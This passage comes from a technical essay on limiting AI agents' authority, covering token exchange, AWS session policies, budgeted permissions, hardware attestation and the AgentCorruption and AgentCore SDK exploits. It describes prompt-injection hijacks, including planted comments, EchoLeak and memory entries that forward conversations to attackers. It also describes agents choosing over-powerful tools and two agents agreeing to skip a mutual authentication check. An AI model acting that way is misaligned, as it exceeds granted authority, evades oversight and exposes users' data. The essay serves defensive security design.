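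This design includes two of the three sets. The tag represents the human grant, but only coarsely, because it identifies a department rather than what an individual may see. The role sets a ceiling by permitting only two kinds of read operation. Nothing represents the task, so a question about one customer gives access to every sales record in the table for 15 minutes. The same demonstration also searches a document store, where AWS's permission system cannot inspect the filter that separates departments. There the agent uses its own role and its code applies the filter, the arrangement AWS criticizes elsewhere in the post. AWS acknowledges the difference and suggests a separate store for each department where isolation must be stricter.

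### Token exchange

OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, is the usual way to turn a person's token into a narrower one. A client sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person, and may add an actor token, which represents whoever is acting for that person. It can also name the service it wants to call (the audience) and the scope it wants. For the billing repair, the harness would send the engineer's token as the subject and the agent's SVID as the actor. If the token service calculates the intersection, the new token could contain:

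```
"sub":   "engineer"
"act":   { "sub": "repair-agent" }
"aud":   "repository-service"
"scope": "billing:read billing:write shared:read"
```

The "sub" field identifies the person who delegated authority and the "act" field identifies the agent, so the repository service can log both. A service that receives the token by mistake should reject it, because the token's audience is a different service.

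Amazon's login service, Cognito, added token exchange in November 2026. Before that, according to AiSeek's *Cognito Adds OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange Under RFC 8693* (2026), a program acting for a user had to forward the user's original token, or its developers had to build their own system for issuing new ones. The replacement token can have a narrower scope and a single audience. Cognito can also issue it without a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that would let the agent keep obtaining new tokens. *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026) presents the feature mainly as an end to forwarding, which is an improvement in itself because a forwarded token works at every service that accepts the user.

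The protocol provides a place for each part of the intersection but does not require any server to calculate it. RFC 8693 lets the server's policy decide what to grant, so a server that copies the user's full scope into the new token still complies. The actor token is also optional, and Cognito adds the "act" claim only if the client sends that token. In AWS's example with Salesforce, the configuration reads "Actor token: None" and the agent's code requests an empty list of scopes. Salesforce still applies the user's sharing rules, so the salesperson cannot see other people's records through the agent. But the exchange does not separately identify the acting agent, and the code does not request a scope limited to the task.

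Services also differ in what their scopes can express. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that uses a classic GitHub token with the scope "repo". This scope gives roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, access to everything the user can reach. Classic scopes can't express a narrower permission such as "read shared, write billing". GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can name individual repositories and permissions, but a company whose agents call 20 services has to translate its pairs of actions and resources into 20 different sets of scopes, and an agent's access to each service can be only as narrow as that service's scopes allow.

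A token also records the person's permissions when it was issued, so it can keep working after they lose access. A short lifetime only limits how long this lasts. If the engineer loses access to billing at 10:05, a 15-minute token issued at 10:02 keeps working until 10:17 unless the repository service checks the engineer's current permissions or the company revokes the token.

### Session policies on AWS

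AWS's permission system can limit a program's access to what a task needs. The program assumes a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials. If it attaches a session policy to the request, the credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. AWS recommends that an agent do this separately for each tool. In its sample code, an agent assumes a data role with AWS's standard read-only policy attached, so for the next hour the credentials allow it only to read, even if the role permits deletion.

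A permission boundary works in a similar way over a longer period. A security team attaches it to a role to set the maximum permissions the role can ever grant, so it is well suited to limiting an agent. AWS lists omitting boundaries as a common mistake with agents, because an agent that can create or edit policies could otherwise raise its own permissions.

A company can build the whole formula from these parts. The role and its boundary set the ceiling, tags from a signed login supply the human grant, and the session policy sets the task scope. In June, AWS (2026) also began letting a company's own applications find which accounts and roles a signed-in user has and get temporary credentials for them. An agent could use this to act within the user's authority, but it would receive the permissions of a role designed for a person, which would still need to be narrowed to the task.

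How well a session policy protects depends heavily on who attaches it. In AWS's sample, the agent's own program does. This protects against a model that picks the wrong tool, but not against an attacker who gains control of the harness or gets the model to run a shell command that assumes the role again without a session policy. AWS notes that agents with shell access can bypass the MCP servers where developers place such controls. A token service outside the runtime could instead attach the policy and give the agent only the resulting credentials. For this to work, the agent's own role must not be allowed to assume the broad role directly. Developers who use a ready-made coding assistant often can't change how it requests credentials. For them, AWS recommends narrow roles made for agents, with boundaries that apply regardless of what the developer chooses.

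An AWS session policy does not always keep an agent within its task's scope. A resource such as a storage bucket can have its own policy listing who may use it. If that policy names the agent's role, the session policy still limits access. But if it names the particular session, AWS adds the permission after applying the session policy, so the agent can use the bucket even when its task scope excludes it. Sessions can reuse the same name (AWS's sample uses a fixed one), so a rule someone wrote for one task may also apply to later tasks. An explicit denial in the session policy blocks this access, because in AWS a denial overrides any permission.

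In late November AWS added another STS call, GetScopedCredentials. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, a post on AWS's logs, the engineer Steele (2026) calls it "extremely relevant" to limiting what agents can reach. The post is mainly about a related feature that adds login details to the log. In Steele's sample record, one field identifies the user, aidan, and another gives the agent, Amp, and its session number, so an investigator can trace a deleted bucket to one conversation.

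### Narrowing at each hand-off

Agents increasingly start other agents. Suppose the repair agent, which holds three pairs, asks a sub-agent to find out when the shared library changed. For the authority to shrink at every step, the sub-agent's authority has to be

sub-agent's authority = parent's effective authority ∩ sub-agent's ceiling ∩ subtask scope

If the malicious comment has reached the sub-agent and the sub-agent requests "read shared, read payroll", it gets only "read shared", because its parent could not read payroll. A token service that started again from the engineer's grant would allow both, because the engineer may read payroll and the sub-agent's ceiling permits it too. The parent's task limit would then be lost at the first hand-off. The next exchange therefore has to use the narrowed token as its subject token, and the server has to refuse any scope wider than that token's.

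RFC 8693 can record the delegation chain by nesting "act" claims, with the current actor in the outermost claim and earlier actors inside it. Under the standard, services base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors are recorded for information, which helps an auditor reconstruct what happened, so the token's scope has to limit what the agent can do. Some other credential formats build the limits into the credential itself, and a holder can add limits before passing it on but cannot remove any. Parkinson and colleagues see these formats as one basis for safe delegation between agents.

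South lists chains of this kind among the unsolved problems because they lack clear mechanisms for reducing scope. Limits can also be lost at a tool server, even in a chain with no sub-agents. An agent may authenticate properly to an MCP server, which must then make its own request to GitHub or Salesforce. MCP had not fully standardized that step when South wrote, and developers often built their own solutions. If the server uses one powerful key for every caller, the limits on the agent's token don't restrict the server's request. Standards groups were still working on delegation in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF meeting in San Francisco that month discussed agent identification in its OAuth and workload identity groups, and in an exploratory session on tracing how agents use delegated authority.

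### Who writes the task scope

The human grant and the agent ceiling exist before the task starts, but a person or a system has to derive the task scope from a request such as "fix the billing test". South observes that a click on a button in ordinary software clearly records what the user intended, whereas an agent may have to work out the limits of its authority from an email thread, a voice message or a scanned invoice.

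If the engineer lists the pairs by hand, the scope reflects only what the engineer knew at the start, which probably did not include the shared library. If an administrator writes one scope for all repairs, it has to cover the most demanding of them, and South says that such advance authorization conflicts with least privilege. If the agent asks for each extension, the engineer faces the stream of prompts that NIST warns about. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that users would be likely to approve a malicious request among them, though it does not show that they approved carelessly, since most of the requests may well have been legitimate.

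The model could also choose its own permissions. It has the most information about what the work requires, but it tends to take more than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a lower-privilege tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, even without an attacker. An attacker's text can push models further toward that choice.

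A company could have a separate program derive the scope from the engineer's words alone, before the agent reads anything else, so that a stranger's comment could not influence the scope. But the program would also leave out "shared", because only the test's error message shows that the repair involves the library, and the agent has not read it yet. Once the company allows extensions based on what the agent finds, the honest request for "shared" and the planted request for "payroll" are made in the same way, with the model reading some text and then requesting another repository.

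### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting the scope grow during the work and counting that growth against a budget. Their design puts an issuer between the agent and the services. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and may request more within limits that its owner has set. The organization's security team also sets a ceiling, which forbids certain individual actions and dangerous combinations of actions. Each extension expires automatically, and while the agent holds it, the issuer deducts an amount for it from the budget, which refills over time.

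An intersection of pairs can't express limits on combinations of permissions. Reading a private repository may be fine, and so may writing to a public one, but an agent that does both can leak the private code. Parkinson and colleagues track three properties of permissions, and no session may combine all three: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a channel to the outside or the power to change things. The properties stay with the session after the permission ends, because what the agent has read is still in its context. Sub-agents inherit them, so an agent can't escape the rule by reading with one program and publishing with another.

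The cost per minute depends on the power of what the agent holds and on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the weight of a permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests, including refused ones. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the session has one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5; if it has two, s is 3. The issuer refuses the third whatever the budget. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. With the suggested settings, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20.

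The paper's worked example resembles the billing repair. A coding agent works for a user who owns one public repository, contributes to another, and has 48 private ones. The budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 per minute. The agent has to fix a failing build in the user's own public repository. Its baseline permissions let it read public issues, which strangers can write, so the session already has the first property. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access brings in a second property, so the rate for both permissions becomes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent reads for six minutes and then requests write access. Because of its earlier request, the combined rate is now 14. It finishes six minutes later and gives both permissions back, having used a total of 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would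 have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

In another session, an issue in the second public repository contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The hijacked agent requests one private repository per minute. By the eighth, the rate at which it uses its budget has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. When it tries to publish the code by opening a pull request in the public repository, the ceiling blocks it. A ninth private repository would exceed its limits, so the issuer combines that request and the next 21 into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent assigned to summarize issues has requested 22 private repositories. The budget then runs out, and the agent loses all eight private repositories after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

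These numbers come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings for illustration and caution against reading it as an empirical result. The simulation confirms that the rules behave as designed, but it cannot test what they call the central hypothesis, that a real model would take the cheaper path in the repair. They propose experiments to separate the effect of seeing prices from the effect of having a limited budget.

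The limits on a hijacked agent do not depend on how the model behaves. Each unit of power uses at least one unit of budget per minute, so the budget caps how much extra authority the agent can hold over time. In an hour it can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units unless the owner approves more. In a session with two of the three properties, where every permission uses at least three times as much budget, 900 units allow at most 300 minutes of read access, or five private repositories for the full hour. But the cap limits how long an agent holds a permission, and copying a repository can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the bound limits exposure rather than harm, and would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or have someone approve each use. The guarantees also require that every credential the agent can reach passes through the issuer and that someone has labeled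 the properties correctly, which is hard for a company with old keys in its configuration files.

### Scopes that are too tight and scopes an attacker can influence

A scope that leaves out "shared" stops the repair until somebody extends it. The delay may be trivial for one test but serious for an agent that runs overnight. Tight scopes can also weaken security if the engineer gives the agent a broad token to stop the requests for more access. In the elastic design, the prohibition on combinations also blocks legitimate work. An engineer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs an exception or a trusted process that cleans the code first. Starting a new session doesn't help if that session has to read the same code.

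An attacker who can influence the task scope may do irreversible damage, but only within the other two sets, the human grant and the ceiling. If the malicious comment fully controlled the task scope of the billing repair, the agent would have 80 pairs but still could not deploy. For the trainee's request, it would have 40, all reads. That authority is still enough to leak the payroll settings, which is a reason to keep secrets out of the human grant where possible or exclude them through the ceiling. For the same reason, an organization cannot rely on "no more access than the person" when that person can reach almost everything.

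How tight the first scope should be therefore depends on what the extra permission could do. Letting the agent read a library that half the company uses risks little and saves an interruption. A person should decide whether it can read payroll, and Parkinson and colleagues would explain the request to that person using facts the issuer holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and the session's properties. An attacker could have worded the agent's own account of why it needs payroll. For the "shared" library, the token service might check whether billing lists it as a dependency and, if so, approve the extension without asking anyone. A stranger who can only comment on the bug report could not abuse this rule, though an attacker who can already edit the dependency list could.

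## The view that only hardware evidence should unlock authority

Before a token service limits the repair agent to billing, it must verify that the caller is the repair agent. SPIRE relies on the machine's kernel to identify the caller, so an intruder who controls the kernel can collect any identity registered for the machine. The intruder could replace the agent's harness with a version that adds a back door to every fix and still get a genuine SVID for it. The token service would then grant write access to the altered program. All the signatures would be valid because the false information entered the system before signing.

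Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent can present a correctly issued SVID while running a compromised model on tampered infrastructure. People who take the strict view conclude that a company should withhold sensitive authority until it has evidence from a component that the host's software cannot control. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) extends the argument to audit logs. Without hardware attestation, a company cannot verify that a log reflects what ran, because whoever controls the host could have rewritten it.

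The argument is especially strong in the cloud, where customers run agents on other people's machines. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that prompt filters, sandboxes and isolation policies are software, so anyone who controls a lower layer can bypass them. A cloud operator with access to the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines, can read an agent's conversations in plain text. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data would prevent this, but they slow the work by a factor of 100 to 10,000. A model response that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and more than a day.

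### What a trusted execution environment protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers similar protection at a much lower cost. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and blocks access by other software, including the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. A company can move an existing agent into one with little change, but must then trust everything else inside it, including its operating system. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory.

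Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 75% of organizations said they were adopting this technology. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were testing it.

### From measurement to credential

Suppose the company moves the repair agent into a confidential virtual machine. The agent could then obtain its credential as follows.

1. The host loads the virtual machine's first components, and the processor computes a hash of them. Those components measure whatever they load next, such as the agent's image.
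2. A program inside the TEE generates a key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program passes a hash of the nonce and its public key to the processor. The processor signs this hash together with the measurement. The signed statement is a quote (AMD calls it an attestation report).
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement and firmware version with the values it expects. It also recomputes the hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received.
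6. If everything matches, the issuer signs a certificate for that public key, or encrypts a secret so that only the matching private key can open it.

With ‖ for joining two pieces of data and H for a hash function, the quote is

quote = Sign(measurement ‖ firmware version ‖ H(nonce ‖ public key))

The host relays all these messages and can block them, but the verifier will detect any change. An intruder who controls the host's kernel can no longer get a credential for the altered harness, because the processor takes the measurement itself and the kernel has no access to the signing key.

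### Replay and relay

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save a quote from the approved agent, shut that agent down, start an altered one and submit the saved quote. Including the public key in the quote makes this harder, because the new certificate works only with the old agent's private key. But an attacker who had exploited a flaw in the agent to copy that key could keep submitting the old quote from any computer and get a new certificate each time, for as long as the verifier accepted that version of the agent. With a nonce, the attacker needs a new signature from the TEE for every request.

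Including a public key in the quote prevents relay attacks. Suppose an attacker runs an altered agent on one machine and can send requests to the approved agent on another. When the verifier sends the altered agent a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the approved agent, receives a genuine quote containing that nonce, and passes it back. The nonce alone would not stop this attack, because the quote is fresh, and the verifier would give the altered agent a usable credential. With the public key in the quote, the credential works only with the matching private key, which is inside the approved agent's TEE, so the attacker cannot use it.

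Forough and colleagues judge several of these hardware mechanisms mature enough for targeted use but find no established framework that combines them to protect a whole agent system. Three proposals each provide part of such a framework.

### Several agents in one confidential virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious design, a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, as impractical at cloud scale. Such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once. Standard attestation also covers the machine image as a whole, even though an agent's behavior depends on parts from different suppliers, including the model, the agent's code and the tools.

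The Omega system runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, on a base layer called the Trusted Agent Platform. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the software that starts after it. The platform runs one level below, along with an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their requests against a policy. Agents and the model run at the lowest level. Agents have no direct network access, so every tool call passes through the orchestrator.

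Omega avoids repeating measurements. On first contact, the user sends a nonce, and Omega returns a hardware report that covers the nonce, a new public key and the GPU's own attestation report. The user and Omega then agree on an encryption key for later requests. For each task, the user sends another nonce, and Omega returns the result with measurements of the agent, model, policies, input and result. After the billing repair, the company could therefore confirm that the approved agent had produced this change using the approved model.

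Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, a total of 25.5 seconds. It can reuse those results, so later tasks need only about 0.2 seconds to attest the input and output. Each agent turn took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU, but 5% to 20% less time than in separate confidential virtual machines. These comparisons exclude Omega's measurement time.

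The prototype does not yet isolate agents by privilege level, so Bodea and colleagues tested it without that feature and without the measured startup. They estimate that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. However, the tests do not show that a hijacked agent could not reach the others in the same virtual machine. Their formal proof covers the attestation protocol. It shows that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, provided that the attestation built into the processor and GPU works correctly.

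### Records of what an agent did

Hardware evidence can also support a record that an auditor reads months later. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, begins with the "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, who or what authorized it, and the outcome. The agent's own runtime writes this record, so an altered runtime can produce a false record with a valid signature. Sokolov compares the record to an aircraft crew's logbook and wants to add something like the sealed flight recorder.

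The proposal uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite with a value of its choice. When a component loads, the TPM updates a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. To record the billing repair, the runtime would combine a hash of the outcome with a nonce from an independent verifier and have the TPM sign the result together with the register values. The verifier would then check the signed quote, in line with the roles in RFC 9334.

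Sokolov tested four cases. The verifier returned "Attested" for a correct quote with a fresh nonce, "Contested" when a different digest went into the register that stood for the model, and "Expired" when the first quote was replayed against a new nonce. It rejected a forged outcome that came with the genuine quote. A separate check of the record decides whether the action was authorized. The most revealing combination, "Authorised, Contested", could mean in the billing example that the engineer did request the repair but a different model carried it out.

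The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, a simplified verifier and an invented record, and the register held a stand-in digest instead of a hash of a real model. It confirms that the components work together, but it did not test the security of actual hardware. An auditor could use such a record to link an outcome to the state of a machine, but could not independently recompute the outcome, because a language model's output is usually partly random and rerunning the model on the same input may not reproduce it.

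### Proof that a guardrail ran

The developer of an agent in a chat service may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives, does or returns. Members of the public who use the agent can't tell whether the guardrail runs, because they have no access to the developer's records. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that the guardrail runs, without requiring the developer to publish the agent.

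The TEE measures an open-source wrapper program that includes the guardrail, but it does not measure the private agent, which loads afterwards. The wrapper controls everything that passes in and out of the agent. When the user sends an input x and the agent produces a response r, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with the hash H(x, r). The user compares the measurement with the public code and recomputes the hash. The design also permits a proof that covers only r, but then a developer could pass off a screened answer as the reply to a different question.

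Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Running the guardrails and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. In one test, the average response took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Each proof added about 0.1 seconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one, although the difference is only about $130 a month. The checks caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to proofs and 100 to responses.

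A response can come with a valid proof and still be unsafe. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test outputs against it until something gets through. And if the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, which is why Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text, such as prompts, after the measurement. They write that nobody should advertise the system as "proof of safety".

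They also trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. That is reasonable for a user who distrusts the developer, but it doesn't help against the dishonest cloud operator that concerns Forough and colleagues.

### What a measurement leaves out

Hardware evidence is strongest for showing what software someone loaded, but some of the things that could go wrong during the billing repair happen later or on another computer.

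| Event | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the harness before the agent starts | It changes, and the verifier refuses the credential |
| The harness downloads altered instructions after it starts | None, unless the harness measures what it downloads |
| A malicious comment hijacks the model at 10:05 | None |
| The provider of a remote model replaces it with another | None |
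| The build team releases a harmless update | It changes, and the verifier refuses the credential until someone updates the expected value |

The malicious comment is the hardest case for the strict view, because the hijacked agent can still produce fresh quotes with the correct measurement and key. Forough and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. In a TEE, Copilot would have read the same email, and its measurement would not have changed. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and rely on the orchestrator's policy to restrain a hijacked agent. A TEE also prevents the host's security software from inspecting the agent's memory, which removes one way to detect the hijacking.

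Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attestation of the substrate (the code and the machine) from attestation of behavior, which remains an open problem. They argue that for fixed code with a predictable path, attesting the substrate effectively attests the behavior. This claim is too strong even for ordinary software, which is easier to predict than an agent. Tymshare's compiler was fixed code, yet one unexpected filename caused it to overwrite the company's billing records.

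Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest narrowing the gap by including an agent's complete set of tools in the measurement at startup, though they present the idea as speculative. A service could then verify that the repair agent had no deployment tool. This works only if the tools stay fixed for the session, and the measurement can't show whether the tools suit the task. Tools that are harmless individually may also leak data when combined.

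Proponents of this view also cite an experiment in which two agents were told to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. The decision to demand an attestation quote therefore has to be made in ordinary code that the model cannot override.

Remote models cause a different problem because the quote doesn't show which model answered. In the guardrail experiment, the agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's service. The public wrapper shows which service it calls, and certificate checks can establish that it reached the real one, but Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust that service. Omega avoids the problem by running the model on a confidential GPU inside the measured system. Its main tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models that most companies reach over a network. Attestation would cover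 those models only if their providers attested their own servers.

GPU protection also has gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's system, found that the system protects bulk data but not always the information around it. For example, it encrypts the content of certain messages to the GPU but not the details of the queue that carries them. The system's proprietary components also make it difficult for outsiders to analyze.

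### Keeping the expected values up to date

Frequent releases make reference values hard to maintain, as they do image hashes in SPIRE, and a verifier also needs new values whenever the operating system or firmware changes. In Omega, the monitor contains the reference values for the software it starts, so updating that software requires a new monitor, which changes the measurement users must expect from the hardware.

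Even a repair can make measurements differ from their expected values. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. This changes the measurements, and older drivers did not recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation failed on working hardware. NVIDIA runs a service that supplies expected values for its products, so customers don't have to collect them, but customers then depend on NVIDIA to keep the values correct.

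Administrators can reduce such failures by leaving the values for old versions on the approved list. But if an old version has a known flaw, an attacker can install it, obtain a valid quote and then exploit the flaw. If administrators remove old values promptly, they prevent this attack but lock out machines that have not updated yet.

### When the attacker holds the machine

A quote also depends on keys inside the hardware staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain these keys. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they observed traffic between the processor and its memory and extracted the key behind the attestation of an Intel machine that was fully up to date and had Intel's trusted status. With the key they could sign quotes for programs that ran outside any TEE. They also presented a GPU attestation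 from another computer as their own and extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the move from personal computers to servers, when chipmakers adopted a weaker form of encryption so they could protect far more memory. They report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix this in existing processors with an update.

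Intel and AMD do not accept that the attack breaks a promise, because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In a longer statement on two related attacks, Intel (2025) advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and adds that a newer integrity feature helps against one type of attack. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

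Whether the makers' answer is good enough depends on whom the customer distrusts. If a company trusts its cloud provider to keep the servers physically secure, a TEE still protects it from an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely. A company that bought the technology to avoid trusting the provider at all has lost much of the protection it wanted. The risk is greatest in open networks, such as some blockchains, that accept any machine that presents a valid quote. An attacker who extracts the key from one machine can forge quotes for any code, and a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor would accept them.

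One remedy is to accept quotes only from particular processors in known, guarded locations. Intel says owners can support this by identifying their machines' certificates during attestation. Secret Labs, which runs a network affected by the attack, calls such physical access "effectively impossible in a data center". It has joined Proof of Cloud, a consortium of operators who check that one another's servers are inside cloud providers' facilities. A research paper also called *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the TEE's quote with a TPM's to show where a confidential virtual machine is running. It assumes that some authority can certify the platform's physical security.

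These measures again require trust in whoever guards the machines. That is a small concession for the company in the billing example, because it already rents servers from AWS. The measures don't help with personal computers, where the user has physical possession of the machine and the evidence usually comes from other mechanisms, such as device-held keys.

### Which permissions should require a quote

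Kurtz and Krawiecka would use TEEs for the riskiest agents, those that can reach sensitive data, work across organizations, or run models whose origin software checks cannot verify. They would first have the company register its agents, assign each one an owner, and deploy SPIFFE, because attesting an agent that nobody has registered or taken responsibility for has little use.

Requiring attestation only for actions that are hard to reverse fits the evidence better than requiring it for all authority. The token service could let the repair agent read and write billing with only its SVID, since the company can review and reverse those changes. It could require a fresh quote from a processor on the company's list before releasing a key that signs software for customers. If a memory repair then caused attestation to fail, the agent could still fix the test, and only the release would have to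 wait.

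## The view that every action must be checked, because a correctly identified agent can be hijacked

On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one chat message to a public agent was enough to obtain its temporary credentials, which gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region. The agent followed an attacker's instruction even though nobody had altered its code or runtime and AWS had issued its credentials correctly.

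People who want every action checked expect most serious attacks to hijack correctly identified agents. Prompt injection can do this because it changes the instructions an agent follows but not its code, runtime or credentials. Every check completed before the agent starts work still passes, including a hardware quote, which does not measure what the model reads later.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call such a program a "hijacked authorized agent". They write that on supercomputing clusters, which many research groups share, the defender's "toolkit checks identity, but not intent." A hijacked agent passes authentication and authorization because it has a valid login and can do its damage with files its user is allowed to open. Monitoring the network helps little, because the agent constantly exchanges encrypted messages with its model, and an attacker can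 have it put stolen data in them.

### One hijacked agent and a default role

AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine and gives it an execution role, the set of AWS permissions the agent works under. Customers who did not write their own role got a default one. According to Zenity, AWS had not scoped this default role to the individual agent, so it covered AgentCore resources across the region.

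| Permission in the default role | What the researchers could reach with it |
|---|---|
| List log groups | The names of all agents and memory stores in the region |
| Download container images | Every agent's source code, and anything else in the image |
| Invoke agents | Internal agents that had no public access |
| List sessions and events | Private conversations of all users |
| Create and delete events | The conversation history and long-term memory of other agents |
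| Read secrets and API keys | Keys and OAuth secrets for outside services |

The researchers also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory, instructing each agent to fetch instructions from an attacker-controlled address before every answer. The stolen credentials would expire within hours, but the entries would remain. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) adds that such entries could keep forwarding users' conversations to an attacker after the original way in had closed.

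Zenity reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12. On February 14 AWS moved AgentCore to a newer version of the service that hands out credentials, which makes them harder to extract through an agent. AWS closed the credentials report as "informative" in April. On June 22 Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged. On September 29 it found them much reduced, and the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or open AWS's store of secrets. Zenity does not know exactly when AWS made the change.

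AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Spcnet.it found no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the research, and no entry for it in the public catalog of software flaws. AWS is right that a customer could have attached a narrower role, but busy teams tend to keep the default. Zenity and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, both criticized this default. Unit 42 called the role that AWS's starter toolkit creates "a significant security risk" because it let one agent read another's memory.

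The case supports narrow authority at least as strongly as it supports checking every action. Cornelißen points out that only the chat message was new, and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. If the public agent had run under its own narrow role, the damage would have been limited to that agent.

The case also shows that the service receiving a call has to check it. The stolen credentials worked outside AWS's platform, so an attacker could make calls with them from any computer. A check inside the agent's harness would have missed those calls, and only the AWS services that received them could have refused them.

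### Two flaws in the AgentCore SDK

An attacker can also reach an agent's credentials through a flaw in the software around the model. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such flaws, which the security company BeyondTrust published on September 28. AgentCore includes a sandbox, the Code Interpreter, in which agents can run code. A function in AWS's Python software development kit (SDK) that installs packages there did not check package names strictly enough. An attacker could use a malicious package name to run commands in the sandbox and read the credentials of its execution role.

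The first flaw, CVE-2026-12530, affected versions 1.1.3 through 1.6.0 of the SDK. AWS tried to fix it in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust then found a way past the new check. AWS fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-16796, in version 1.18.1 and lists all earlier versions as affected. AWS scored both flaws at 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a later version.

An attack required a vulnerable version of the SDK, attacker input that reached the function that installs packages, and a customized sandbox with a role attached. The input could come from a document the agent processed or from a dependency list in an untrusted repository. The repair agent would be exposed if it installed whatever packages the billing repository listed and a stranger could propose changes to that list. AWS advises customers to upgrade and not to pass untrusted or model-generated package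 names to the function.

BeyondTrust found that the sandbox's isolation from other virtual machines held. The role's permissions therefore determined how much an attacker could do next, as they had in AgentCorruption. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS. It also warns that an attacker's calls could look like the application's ordinary activity in AWS's logs. An investigator who checked only which identity made each call, and whether it had permission, would find nothing wrong.

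### What a short credential lifetime buys

Engineers usually respond to credential theft by making credentials expire sooner. The benefit is easy to calculate when a thief has the credential, but it is much smaller when the agent itself has been hijacked.

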